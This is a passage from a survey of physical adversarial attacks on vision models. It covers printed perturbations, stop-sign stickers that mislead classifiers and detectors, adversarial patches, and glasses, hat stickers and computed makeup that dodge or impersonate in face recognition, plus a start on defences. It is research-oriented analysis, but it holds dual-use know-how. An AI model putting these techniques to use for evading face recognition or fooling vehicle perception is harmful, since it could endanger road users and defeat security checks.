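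Distance removes detail. A road sign that is 64 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 10 metres is only 16 pixels wide from 40 metres, so each pixel averages an area that used to fill 16. If a perturbation brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour by the same amount, the changes cancel once a single pixel covers both, but a large block of pixels that are all brightened equally stays brighter. Blur, JPEG compression and resizing also tend to destroy fine detail first. An oblique angle squeezes the pattern in one direction, and the target model's cropping shifts it within the frame.

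Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much printing and photographing together damage a perturbation. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in ordinary indoor light. Software cropped and straightened each picture. They tested the pictures on Inception v3, the same network they had used to compute the perturbations.

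Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful adversarial images that the model labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. An adversarial image is successful if the model labelled the image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table gives percentages for 102 randomly chosen images per method. The last method is a targeted attack towards the label to which the model gives the lowest probability.

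| Method (budget 16/255) | Wrong label, image file | Wrong label, photograph | Wrong label, photograph of unaltered image | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 63.7 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 12.5 |
| Iterated | 71.6 | 51.0 | 27.1 | 40.4 |
| Iterated, least likely label | 99.0 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 72.2 |

The least-likely-label attack was the strongest on the digital files but the weakest on the photographs. Much of its remaining error probably came from printing and photography, since the model also mislabelled 28.9% of the unaltered images after they were printed and photographed. Single-step perturbations survived this process best, and they had also transferred between models better than plain iterated ones. Attacks with smaller perturbation limits did worse, and at 4/255 the destruction rate for FGSM was 46.7%.

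When Kurakin and colleagues kept only image files that the model mislabelled with at least 80% confidence, printing and photography destroyed 60.0% of the iterated perturbations, up from 40.4%. They suspect that the iterated attack reaches such confidence through fine adjustments that are lost in the process.

They also applied one change at a time to 1,000 image files. Altering brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the single-step and plain iterated examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterated ones. Finally, they showed some printouts to a phone app that ran a different model. The app mislabelled the printouts, which demonstrated physical transfer, but they reported no success rate.

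### The objection from distance

Kurakin's camera was always close to the page and nearly straight in front of it, but a car approaches a road sign from far away and its view keeps changing. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that the distance and changing view would defeat the attack for most of the car's approach.

They tested YOLO, an object detector. A detector draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels it, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole picture. The team printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They computed some perturbations on YOLO itself and others on a separate traffic-sign classifier, so the second group tests transfer. The table shows the percentage of signs YOLO detected, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

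| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (100 signs) | 65 | 28 |
| One step, computed on YOLO | 57 | 29 |
| Iterated, computed on YOLO | 29 | 27 |
| Unaltered (30 other signs) | 67 | 30 |
| One step, computed on the classifier | 47 | 7 |
| Iterated, computed on the classifier | 40 | 20 |

The iterated attack on YOLO more than halved detection at 0.5 metres and made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. But YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent. The single-step perturbations from the classifier worked better at the larger distance, where YOLO detected about two of the 30 signs instead of nine. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the perturbations' coarser patterns. The sample is small, but the results suggest that distance makes fine patterns ineffective, not all patterns.

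The team also drove a car towards altered signs. YOLO detected them about as well as unaltered printed ones, except in two frames, where it labelled one a sports ball. The perturbations were large, at 51/255 for the single-step attack, but none of the attacks accounted for distance or angle.

### Averaging over views

Within days, Athalye (2017) published the first reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*, in which he agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. In his example, Inception v3 labelled an altered photograph of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. He then computed perturbations that kept working when he enlarged, rotated or shifted the picture.

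Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call the method expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a collection of views T, such as different angles, sizes and light levels, and looks for the x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random view from T, P is the probability the surrogate assigns to the chosen label y*, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view. Many transfer attacks average gradients over transformed copies of an image. This attack does the same over random views, with transformations that imitate how the object might appear on camera.

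Athalye's group found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive rotation, shifting and resizing together than to survive rotation alone.

To attack a solid object, the attacker changes its surface colours and renders each view of it by computer. Once the angle and lighting are fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to calculate. In tests with 20 random target labels for each of ten digital objects, the surrogate gave the chosen label in 83.4% of simulated views on average.

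They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour. The printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so they added random colour errors, camera noise and changes in light to the views. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, gave another wrong label in 31% and was right in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints every time.

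These results answered the objection more fully for angle than for distance. In the simulated views, the farthest camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, and the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen views. Inception v3 was both the surrogate and the model tested, so the turtle is evidence that a perturbation can survive printing and photography, but not that it can transfer to another model.

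### Why more views don't guarantee transfer

Athalye described his method as an attack on a large ensemble of classifiers that each rescale the picture differently before labelling it. Model augmentation uses the same idea, so averaging over views may also help a perturbation transfer, as it does in DIM.

But every view still passes through the same surrogate. In the earlier linear example, surrogate A has weights (2, −1, 1). If the views differ only in brightness, each multiplies all pixel values by a positive number s, and the gradient of A's score is s · (2, −1, 1). Averaging these gradients doesn't change their signs, so the attacker computes the same step that failed to mislead the target. Shifts and rotations would change the gradient more, but they can't reveal a feature that the target uses and the surrogate ignores.

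To make a perturbation work across different views and models, an attacker can average over both at once. Brown, Mané and colleagues did this with five ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial Patch* (2017).

### Strong changes in a small area

Brown's group also allowed the perturbation to be visible. In a linear model with weights of equal size, a change confined to a tenth of the image must be ten times as large to shift the score as much, for example 160/255 instead of 16/255. A change that large is easy to see but much harder for a printer or camera to erase. A colour error of 10 levels is more than half of a 16-level change but only a sixteenth of a 160-level change.

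*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) suggests a further reason why faint perturbations survive less well than visible ones. Faint perturbations may work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which small changes easily disturb, whereas the network may recognise a pattern in visible ones, as it would recognise an object.

A mask M limits the area. It contains 1 wherever the attacker may change the image and 0 everywhere else. In the notation of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, a pattern p then turns the image x into

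x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Brown and colleagues optimised the patch p over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so one patch should work in any scene. They computed patches on four of the networks and tested them digitally on the fifth, using 400 images for each patch size. These patches were far more effective at producing the label "toaster" than the control, a picture of an ordinary toaster.

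The printed test was less demanding because its target, VGG16, was one of the five surrogates. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table correctly with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence once the researchers had put the patch beside the fruit. The patch also misled a third-party phone app whose model the team had not used, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. The team thought this might be because they hadn't optimised the patch for printing. The unfamiliar model could equally have been the cause, and the experiment can't separate the two.

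Faint perturbations can survive printing if the attacker accounts for the printer when computing them. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin's test with six images and perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. The researchers calculated the loss from photographs of the printouts instead of from the image files. The model's accuracy on the new photographs fell to zero in many cases, but the same images were weak attacks when given to the model as files. The work took 113 printouts, each photographed by hand, and the method addressed distortion from one printer and camera rather than transfer to an unknown model.

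### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Eykholt's group attacked road signs, with stickers that people might take for graffiti. In place of computer-generated views, they took photographs of a real stop sign from different distances and angles, then added artificial changes in brightness and cropping. They argued that purely simulated views can miss physical effects. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

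λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ]

The xᵢ are the photographs, and Tᵢ moves and distorts the perturbation to match the sign in each one. The first term keeps the perturbation small. NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work on eyeglass frames and penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour c in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from c to all the printable colours q, then adds up the results:

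NPS = Σ_c Π_q |c − q|

The penalty for a colour is the product of its distances from each printable colour, so it is zero if the colour is printable. Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8. A grey of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a grey of 0.75 scores 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275, and a grey of 0.8 scores 0. The penalty therefore pushes each colour towards one that the printer can reproduce. Athalye's group instead made the pattern tolerate random colour errors, which suits a printer whose errors change from print to print.

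In a later attack on detectors, Eykholt's group found that the first term left the pattern pixelated and that this hurt the attack, particularly at a distance. They replaced it with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ |δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|

A row of pixel values 0, 100, 0, 100 has a total variation of 300, while 0, 0, 100, 100 has a total variation of 100. At half the resolution, the first row becomes 50, 50 and loses its pattern, while the second becomes 0, 100 and keeps its contrast. Penalising total variation therefore favours patterns that a distant camera can still record.

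### Stop signs and the cropping dispute

Eykholt's group tested two classifiers of its own, one for US signs and one for German signs with US stop signs added. Each was also the surrogate for its own test, and the group left black-box attacks as an open question. The laboratory tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. For the road tests, a phone in a car recorded the approach from about 250 feet, at no more than 20 miles per hour. The table shows how often the classifier gave the chosen speed limit, in per cent.

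| Attack | Classifier | Laboratory | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers like graffiti | US signs | 66.7 | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100 | 84.8 |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80 | 87.5 |

The test was well controlled, because a laboratory photograph counted only if the classifier recognised an unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. Some successes were narrow, though. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the US classifier gave the speed limit class 37% confidence and the stop class 31%.

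The researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu and colleagues (2017) objected that this removed much of the difficulty. Close cropping and resizing make near and far signs fill the same frame, so the main remaining effect of distance is lost detail. A detector has to find the sign on its own, and its boxes are rarely exact. Lu's team ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

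When Eykholt's group cropped the pictures less carefully, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% on the US classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German one. Both classifiers still gave some wrong label in at least 90% of cases. The attack that failed on the detectors was designed for classifiers, so its failure to transfer to a different kind of model didn't show that an attack designed for detectors would also fail.

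### Attacks designed for detectors

Making a sign disappear from YOLO's output is harder than changing one label. The version that Eykholt's group attacked divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, so the attack has to keep YOLO from detecting a stop sign in any of 1,805 boxes. It lowers the highest stop-sign probability among the boxes, while moving and rotating the sign at random between steps.

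In December 2017, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* reported a sign that YOLO detected only when the camera was close. The same month, Lu's group partly reversed its position with physical signs of its own that misled Faster R-CNN. The group computed three patterns from videos of real signs and printed them. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames when the first pattern was added to video digitally, but in 121 of 185 frames (65%) when the pattern was printed. It detected an ordinary sign nearby in 58% of frames.

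Only the most extreme pattern worked reasonably well in print, and its success depended on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected the printed sign in 17% of frames and the ordinary sign in 92%. Against the sky, the rates were 49% and 63%. The ordinary sign was smaller, which probably made it harder to detect and so understated the attack's effect. YOLO, which was not used to compute the pattern, detected the printed sign in 50% of all frames, but the group reported no YOLO rate for the ordinary sign.

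Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) measured physical transfer more directly in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They computed their patterns on YOLO v2 and ran the recorded videos through both detectors. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Attack and place | YOLO v2 (surrogate) | Faster R-CNN (different model) |
|---|---|---|
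| Poster, indoors | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0 | 58.9 |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5 | 40.2 |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5 | 18.9 |

The poster's success rate was 13 percentage points lower outdoors than indoors on the surrogate, and 46 points lower on the other detector. Physical conditions can therefore weaken an attack more on a model it wasn't built for, so multiplying separate success rates for printing and transfer may be misleading. The stickers transferred worse than the poster both indoors and outdoors, possibly because they left most of the sign unchanged.

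The results include no comparable rates for an unaltered sign. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, which may have missed some ordinary signs too, because it reported an object only above 80% confidence, a much stricter threshold than YOLO's. Each rate also comes from 200 to 250 frames of a short video, and neighbouring frames look alike, so the effective sample is much smaller.

Lu's original claim was too broad, since several later objects misled models over a range of distances and angles. The narrower claim, that a faint perturbation computed for one view usually fails in others, has held up well. The successful objects had visible patterns that researchers designed for many views.

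### Simulated tests and tests with a camera

Printing and photographing objects is slow, so many researchers edit image files to imitate physical attacks. Tong and colleagues argue that these simulations give a cautious estimate of a system's security, because an attacker editing a file faces fewer constraints than one making an object. A system that withstands the best simulated attack should withstand the physical version. The argument depends on finding the best simulated attack, which no test can guarantee. It also doesn't apply to individual patterns, since the faint images in the 2024 printing experiment worked better on paper than as files.

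A test with a real camera may still differ greatly from ordinary use. In their 2024 survey, Wang, Zhou and colleagues separate laboratory tests, in which researchers control the light and camera position, from tests of complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. They cite 26 works for the laboratory setting and four for uncontrolled conditions. Their survey covers only face recognition, but uncontrolled tests cost more than laboratory tests for other objects too.

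More recent work still uses more than one measure. For detectors, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists both the disappearance rate, which is the share of objects the detector misses after the attack, and the reduction in the detection rate. The choice of measure can change how strong an attack looks. Faster R-CNN missed Lu's most extreme sign in 63% of frames, but it also missed the ordinary sign in 26%, so the attack lowered the detection rate by about 36 percentage points.

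Guo's group measures transfer between models, tasks and datasets. A physical attack also has to work with a new printer, camera and place. Testing one printed object on several models, then repeating the test with another camera, would show how much of the drop in attack success comes from changing the model and how much from changing the camera. The test would need an unaltered object of the same size as a control at every distance, but neither physical detector experiment reported one.

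## Glasses, stickers and makeup against face recognition

A face, unlike a road sign, turns, talks and changes expression, so anything worn on it bends and shifts. Researchers have tested printed glasses, stickers and makeup under these conditions, mostly on small groups of volunteers. The table compares the main physical experiments. ArcFace, CosFace and SphereFace are openly available networks that, like FaceNet, turn faces into embeddings.

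| Object | Surrogate | Target | People | Conditions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses (2016) | Same as target | Two closed-set networks | 3 | One windowless room, fixed distance, slight head movement | Bare faces |
| Sticker on a hat (2019) | ArcFace | The same ArcFace model | 10 | Frontal photographs; 4 people also in 11 poses and lights | The same hat without the sticker |
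| Sticker on the forehead (2021) | ArcFace | The same ArcFace model | 10 | Moving camera 50 cm away, three light levels, four expressions | Bare faces |
| Ready-made sticker (2021) | None (queries to the target) | FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace | 9 | Video of turning heads | The same kind of sticker, positioned by a cruder calculation |
| Makeup (2021) | FaceNet | ArcFace | 20 | Walking down a corridor past two cameras | Bare faces and random makeup |

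Only the makeup experiment used a surrogate model different from the target model in its main physical test. The experiments with patterns worn on glasses, hats or foreheads mainly test whether a pattern designed with knowledge of the target model still works once someone makes and wears it.

### Printed glasses

In 2016, researchers trained one network to recognise ten people and another to recognise 143, with three of the researchers included in both groups. They had full access to each network and used it to compute colour patterns for the front of a pair of glasses, which they then printed and wore.

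They chose glasses because a faint change to the whole face would have been lost in printing. In their digital tests, such a change averaged 1.7 brightness levels per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern caused an average error of 22.9 levels. The glasses covered only about 6.5% of the picture, but their colours could change by any amount. The team computed each pattern over many photographs of the wearer and penalised sharp contrasts and unprintable colours. Later attacks on road signs did the same.

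Each researcher tried to dodge both networks. In five of the six tests, the network misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of photographs. In the sixth, the glasses failed in every photograph. That wearer was the only one of the three who had worn glasses in that network's training pictures, and the team suspected that the network had come to associate glasses with him. Larger frames raised his success rate to 80%.

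Impersonation gave less consistent results across six targets picked at random. Four attempts succeeded in at least 87% of photographs, and the other two in 16%. When the researchers accepted an answer only if the network's confidence was high enough, two attempts stayed at 100%, two fell to 75% and 48%, and the two weakest fell to zero.

The physical test had no control with plain or randomly coloured glasses. In a separate digital test on a commercial service, randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition in several pictures, so some of the dodging success in the physical test may have come simply from wearing conspicuous glasses. Chance is a much less likely explanation when the glasses made a network identify the wearer as one particular person in every photograph.

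Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later trained neural networks to generate the patterns. They reported that the resulting glasses were more robust and less conspicuous than earlier ones (*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, 2019).

### Stickers on a hat or forehead

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked an open-set system, unlike the 2016 team. They printed a rectangular sticker for the front of a hat and computed its pattern by minimising

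cos(eₓ, eₐ) + λ · TV

where eₓ is the embedding of the face with the sticker, eₐ is the embedding of the person's stored picture, and TV is the total variation of the pattern. Their simulation bent and tilted the sticker as a hat would, with small random differences between views.

Each of the ten participants, aged 5 to 36, was photographed in the hat with and without the sticker. In most cases, the sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's stored picture by more than 0.5. It had the least effect on two children under ten, whose similarity was already lower in the plain hat. In nearly every case, the photograph with the sticker was more similar to one of 1,000 strangers than to the wearer's stored picture.

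Komkov and Petiushko did not report a success rate, because it would depend on the similarity threshold for a match. For their ArcFace model, they cite thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches an operator accepts. Nine of the ten participants had a similarity of 0.2 or less while wearing the sticker, so they would have gone unrecognised at any of these thresholds.

Four participants wore the same stickers again with their heads tilted or turned and in different light. The similarity rose in some poses, but the stickers still worked. According to the paper, this test was too small for firm conclusions. The stickers also reduced similarity on other face recognition models, though by less.

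*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* introduced PadvFace, a forehead sticker attack that allows for more of what happens to a sticker in use. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind DRAP, trained a small network to predict how colours change when printed and photographed. They also varied the wearer's expression. Instead of treating all simulated conditions equally, the attack begins with the easy ones. It gives each condition i the weight

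pᵢ = 1 − Lᵢ/λ

where Lᵢ is the attack's current loss under that condition, and negative weights count as zero. With λ = 0.5, a condition with a loss of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.2. Raising λ to 1 changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.6, so the harder condition counts for more as the attack proceeds.

The team moved the camera along a rail to give every participant the same range of angles. The table shows average cosine similarities for ten participants. Dodging requires a low similarity, and impersonation requires a high one. The team computed all the stickers on ArcFace, so the last three rows test transfer.

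| Goal and model | Bare face | AdvHat | PadvFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, ArcFace | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Impersonation, ArcFace | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Impersonation, CosFace | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Impersonation, MobileFace | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Impersonation, CurricularFace | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The individual results show that a higher threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. With a threshold of 0.4 on ArcFace, nine of the ten PadvFace wearers would on average have dodged recognition, but only two would have passed as their chosen person. At 0.6, all ten would have dodged recognition and none would have impersonated anyone.

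PadvFace raised the similarity to the chosen person by 0.21 on ArcFace, but by only 0.08 to 0.12 on the other models. These gains don't show whether any impersonation would have succeeded, because each model has its own scale and threshold. On CosFace, for example, the bare faces of different people already had an average similarity of 0.30.

The dodging results are also harder to interpret than those for the hat because they were compared with bare faces. Any sticker covers part of the forehead, and the test did not include a plain sticker to measure that effect. Expression can also change the score. One participant's bare face scored 0.83 when neutral and 0.66 when sad.

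AdvHat did worse in this test than in its own paper. No participant's similarity fell below 0.28, whereas nine of the ten in the original experiment reached 0.2 or less. The people, printer and camera were all different, so one team's similarity scores are a poor guide to what another team would get. Zheng and colleagues call the performance of current physical attacks "far from satisfactory", even when the sticker can be conspicuous.

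### Ready-made stickers placed by querying the target

A ready-made sticker avoids the problem of printing a computed pattern. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) kept the sticker's design fixed and searched for a position and angle that would mislead the target model. This is a score-based query attack, not a transfer attack. In digital tests with their most effective sticker, the attack prevented the three target models from correctly identifying 64% to 76% of faces, using about 480 to 630 queries per success.

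They then filmed nine people turning their heads while wearing real stickers. The models misidentified these people in 82% to 98% of frames, but in only 33% to 60% when the calculation ignored the curve of the face.

The physical attack worked on video for all nine people against all three models. This is surprising because, in the digital tests, even trying every allowed position and a full range of angles failed on 20% to 33% of faces. The paper describes the nine people as "some subjects", so the search may already have found a working position for each of them. If so, the video test shows that a successful digital attack carries over well to a real face, but not how often an attacker would find a working position.

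The digital impersonation attack succeeded on 30% to 51% of faces in a standard collection, but the target was always the person the model already ranked second. Impersonating a person chosen in advance would probably be harder.

Wei and colleagues also measured how well computed patterns for hats and glasses transferred when added to photographs. The hat stickers fooled the three models on 10% to 29% of faces, and the glasses on 10% to 21%. The team presents the much higher rates of its own attack as an improvement, but that attack could query the target hundreds of times, which the transfer attacks could not do.

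### Patches with face-like features

Xiao, Gao and colleagues tried to make patches transfer without queries in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*. They began with momentum and transformed copies, which help faint perturbations transfer. These methods also helped patches, but two results suggested the patches still overfit the surrogate.

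As the team allowed larger changes inside the patch, success on other models first rose and then fell. When the goal was to impersonate someone, a patch that began as part of that person's face transferred much better than one that began as part of the attacker's own.

The team therefore restricted the patch to patterns that look like parts of a face. They used a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a face, and filled the patch with the matching part of that picture. The attack adjusts these numbers instead of individual pixels, so it can change the shape of an eyebrow, for example, but can't easily fill the patch with noise that affects only the surrogate.

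In digital tests, this narrowed the gap between the surrogate's and the target's responses, and the patches transferred better. The tests used patches shaped like glasses and a respirator, with 400 pairs of photographs for each goal in each of two collections. The team also tried the method on physical objects.

The idea fits other evidence on transfer. Perturbations computed on 64 image classifiers contained recognisable fur and antlers, and the designers of the AdvHat stickers thought the patterns on them looked like raised eyebrows. Face recognition models probably differ more in how they respond to noise than in how they respond to eyebrows.

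### Makeup in a corridor

A checkpoint may require people to take off hats and glasses, and a patterned sticker attracts attention. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, tried to avoid both problems with makeup in everyday colours and styles.

Researchers designed makeup to evade the face recognition model ArcFace without using ArcFace in the design. They used gradients from another model, FaceNet, to find the parts of each participant's face that most affected recognition. They then used an editing program to add makeup to a photograph of the participant until FaceNet no longer matched it to that person. A makeup artist copied the result onto the participant's face.

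The participants were ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28. The researchers stored two frontal photographs of each participant in the system, as if the participants were on a watch list. Each participant then walked along a corridor past two cameras three times, once without makeup, once with the computed makeup and once with random makeup. The random makeup was a good control because the artist applied it too, and it was slightly more intense on average than the computed makeup.

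The table gives the percentage of frames in which the system recognised the person, out of all frames in which it detected a face.

| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61 | 31.69 | 0.90 |
| Men | 52.53 | 35.78 | 1.53 |
| All | 47.57 | 33.73 | 1.22 |

All 20 participants were recognised less often in the computed makeup than in the random makeup. With the computed makeup, twelve were not recognised in a single frame, and the highest rate for any participant was 5.22%. Random makeup had a much less predictable effect. It lowered one participant's rate from 35% to 4%, but three participants were recognised slightly more often with it than without makeup.

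These results are good evidence that the design of the makeup mattered, not just its amount or the artist's skill. They also show that a change computed on one face recognition model can mislead another after a person copies it by hand. None of the experiments with glasses or stickers tested transfer this thoroughly on real faces.

The result is much less certain for other systems. It comes from only one pair of models, FaceNet and ArcFace, and the hat and forehead stickers had clearly weaker effects on some models than on others. Both cameras were in the same corridor, and each participant walked past them once in each condition, so the sample is closer to 20 people than to thousands of independent pictures.

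The corridor may also have made dodging easier. Even without makeup, the system recognised people in fewer than half of the frames, so many faces must already have been close enough to the threshold that a moderate change could push them below it. The photographs support this explanation. ArcFace recognised every participant in a frontal photograph with random makeup, yet on video the random makeup lowered the recognition rate by about 14 percentage points.

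The experiment also can't show whether someone without a professional artist could reproduce the makeup accurately enough. The authors say that natural makeup would not raise suspicion, but they report no test with guards or other observers. The 1.22% figure is a share of frames, so it doesn't give the chance that the system identifies a person at some point during a walk. The test system raised an alert only after seven frames, to avoid false alarms.

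### What the attacker knows about the target

The makeup attack aimed only at dodging. FACESEC, by Tong and colleagues, compared dodging with impersonation under the same conditions. The experiments used photographs edited to show computed patterns on glasses, face stickers and face masks.

The table gives averages, in per cent, of the paper's individual success rates for five closed-set systems that each recognise 100 people. "Noise" is a faint perturbation of the whole picture with a budget of 8/255.

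| Goal and attack | Attacker knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, noise | 76 | 79 | 91 | 98 |
| Dodging, mask | 28 | 36 | 68 | 100 |
| Dodging, glasses | 11 | 13 | 55 | 99 |
| Dodging, sticker | 2 | 3 | 40 | 97 |
| Impersonation, noise | 16 | 22 | 58 | 97 |
| Impersonation, mask | 1 | 1 | 7 | 82 |
| Impersonation, glasses | 1 | 1 | 8 | 82 |
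| Impersonation, sticker | 0 | 0 | 4 | 80 |

With full knowledge of the target system, impersonation with a mask succeeded on 60% to 100% of photographs, depending on the system. Without any knowledge of the target, the rate was 0% or 1% on all five systems. Dodging with a transferred mask succeeded 26% to 30% of the time, perhaps partly because the mask hid the nose and mouth, as a plain mask would. Covering half a face can easily prevent a system from recognizing the wearer, but it rarely makes the system identify the wearer as a specific other person.

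Dodging was also easier than impersonation in open-set systems. Masks made without knowledge of the target model dodged FaceNet in 62% of photographs and VGGFace, an older network, in 67%. Impersonation with transferred accessories succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases.

The methods that improve transfer for faint noise helped much less with accessories. When the attacker knew only the training data, combining several surrogates with momentum raised the success rate of noise attacks by up to 55 percentage points. The gain was at most 16 points for masks and almost zero for stickers.

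#### Architecture and training data

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing a system's architecture helps an attacker far more than knowing its training data. The table seems to support this strongly, but two features of the closed-set test probably exaggerate the difference.

Even an attacker who didn't know the training data trained the surrogate on photographs of the same 100 people, from the same collection. A real outsider would usually know less. The team also built each closed-set system by adding a layer to an existing face recognition network and training it further. A surrogate with the same architecture as the target therefore seems to have started from the same trained parameters, which gives the attacker a much greater advantage than knowing the architecture alone.

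The open-set results are a better comparison, because the attacker's network and the target were trained on different collections. Faint noise computed on one version of FaceNet fooled another version on 94% of photographs. Between ArcFace networks that shared training data but differed in depth, the rate was only around 50%. Architecture therefore seems to matter for noise. For masks, knowing the architecture and knowing the training data made a similar difference.

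#### One pattern for many wearers

The team also used full knowledge of the target to compute patterns that each had to work for 20 people. Shared masks still dodged the closed-set systems on 56% to 91% of photographs, compared with only 2% to 62% for shared glasses. A mask covers much more of the face, and its coarse grid of colours is less able to fit the details of one person's picture. The team left shared patterns for impersonation as an open problem.

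### Infrared and projected light

Some attacks change the light on a face instead of adding an object. Wei and colleagues list earlier attacks that used a cap to shine infrared light on the wearer or projected computed patterns onto the face.

Many access-control systems use cameras that record near-infrared light. Researchers had suggested that these systems would be harder to fool, because near-infrared pictures vary less than colour pictures and contain fewer values. To test this, Cohen and Sharif designed attacks on such systems in *Accessorize in the Dark* and adapted them to physical objects. Having fewer values to change limits an attacker, but an accessory can change each one by a large amount. Patterns designed for visible light are little use for testing these systems, because two inks that look different in colour can look the same in near-infrared.

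### Tests on commercial systems

The physical experiments with glasses, hats, forehead stickers and makeup all used research models. Commercial services were tested mainly with digital attacks, and most of those attacks relied on queries instead of transfer.

"Accessorize to a Crime", the 2016 paper on the glasses, tested an attack on Face++, a commercial service that trained a model on pictures its customers uploaded. This model was trained on the same ten people as the paper's smaller network. The attack repeatedly altered the glasses in a photograph according to the names and confidence scores Face++ returned. Four impersonations were tried three times each, and all succeeded after an average of 25 to 134 queries, far below the service's limit of 50,000 free queries a month. But a model for ten people is a much easier target than a large watch list, and these glasses existed only in the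 photographs.

To test transfer, Xiao and colleagues included the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun among the targets for their face-like patches. Both services compare two faces and return a similarity score.

Wei and colleagues tested their ready-made stickers on a commercial service by editing them into photographs. Dodging succeeded on 39% to 46% of faces and impersonation on 35% to 40%, with about 470 to 590 queries per success. On FaceNet, the same stickers dodged recognition on 43% to 80% of faces. The team suggests the service was harder to fool partly because it compresses the pictures it receives.

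## Defences that change the target model

Most models that transfer attacks have misled so far had no defence. A defender can retrain the model to resist perturbations, clean each picture before classifying it, or combine the model's answers on many altered copies of the picture. These defences are meant to keep the model's answer correct despite the attack, whereas others, such as liveness detection for faces, reject suspicious input.

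### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation of each training picture:

min over θ of  E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Finding the exact worst perturbation is too hard, so the trainer attacks the current version of the model and trains it on the resulting pictures with their correct labels. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations each time a picture is used in training. *Fast is Better than Free* (2020) reduced this computation by using a single step. The adversarially trained model in the benchmark of transfer attacks comes from that paper. Once trained, these models run as fast as ordinary ones.

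The lasting drawback of these defences is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports an average accuracy of 71.7% for 17 defended ImageNet models and 75.8% for 68 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the averages are 87.7% and 94.0%. The defended and ordinary models also differ in size and design, so these gaps are only a rough estimate of the loss caused by the defences. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *RobustBlack* that very large models and extensive data augmentation now avoid this loss.

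A model trained on faint noise has practised only on faint noise, so its robustness says little about a bright sticker.

### Cleaning the picture first

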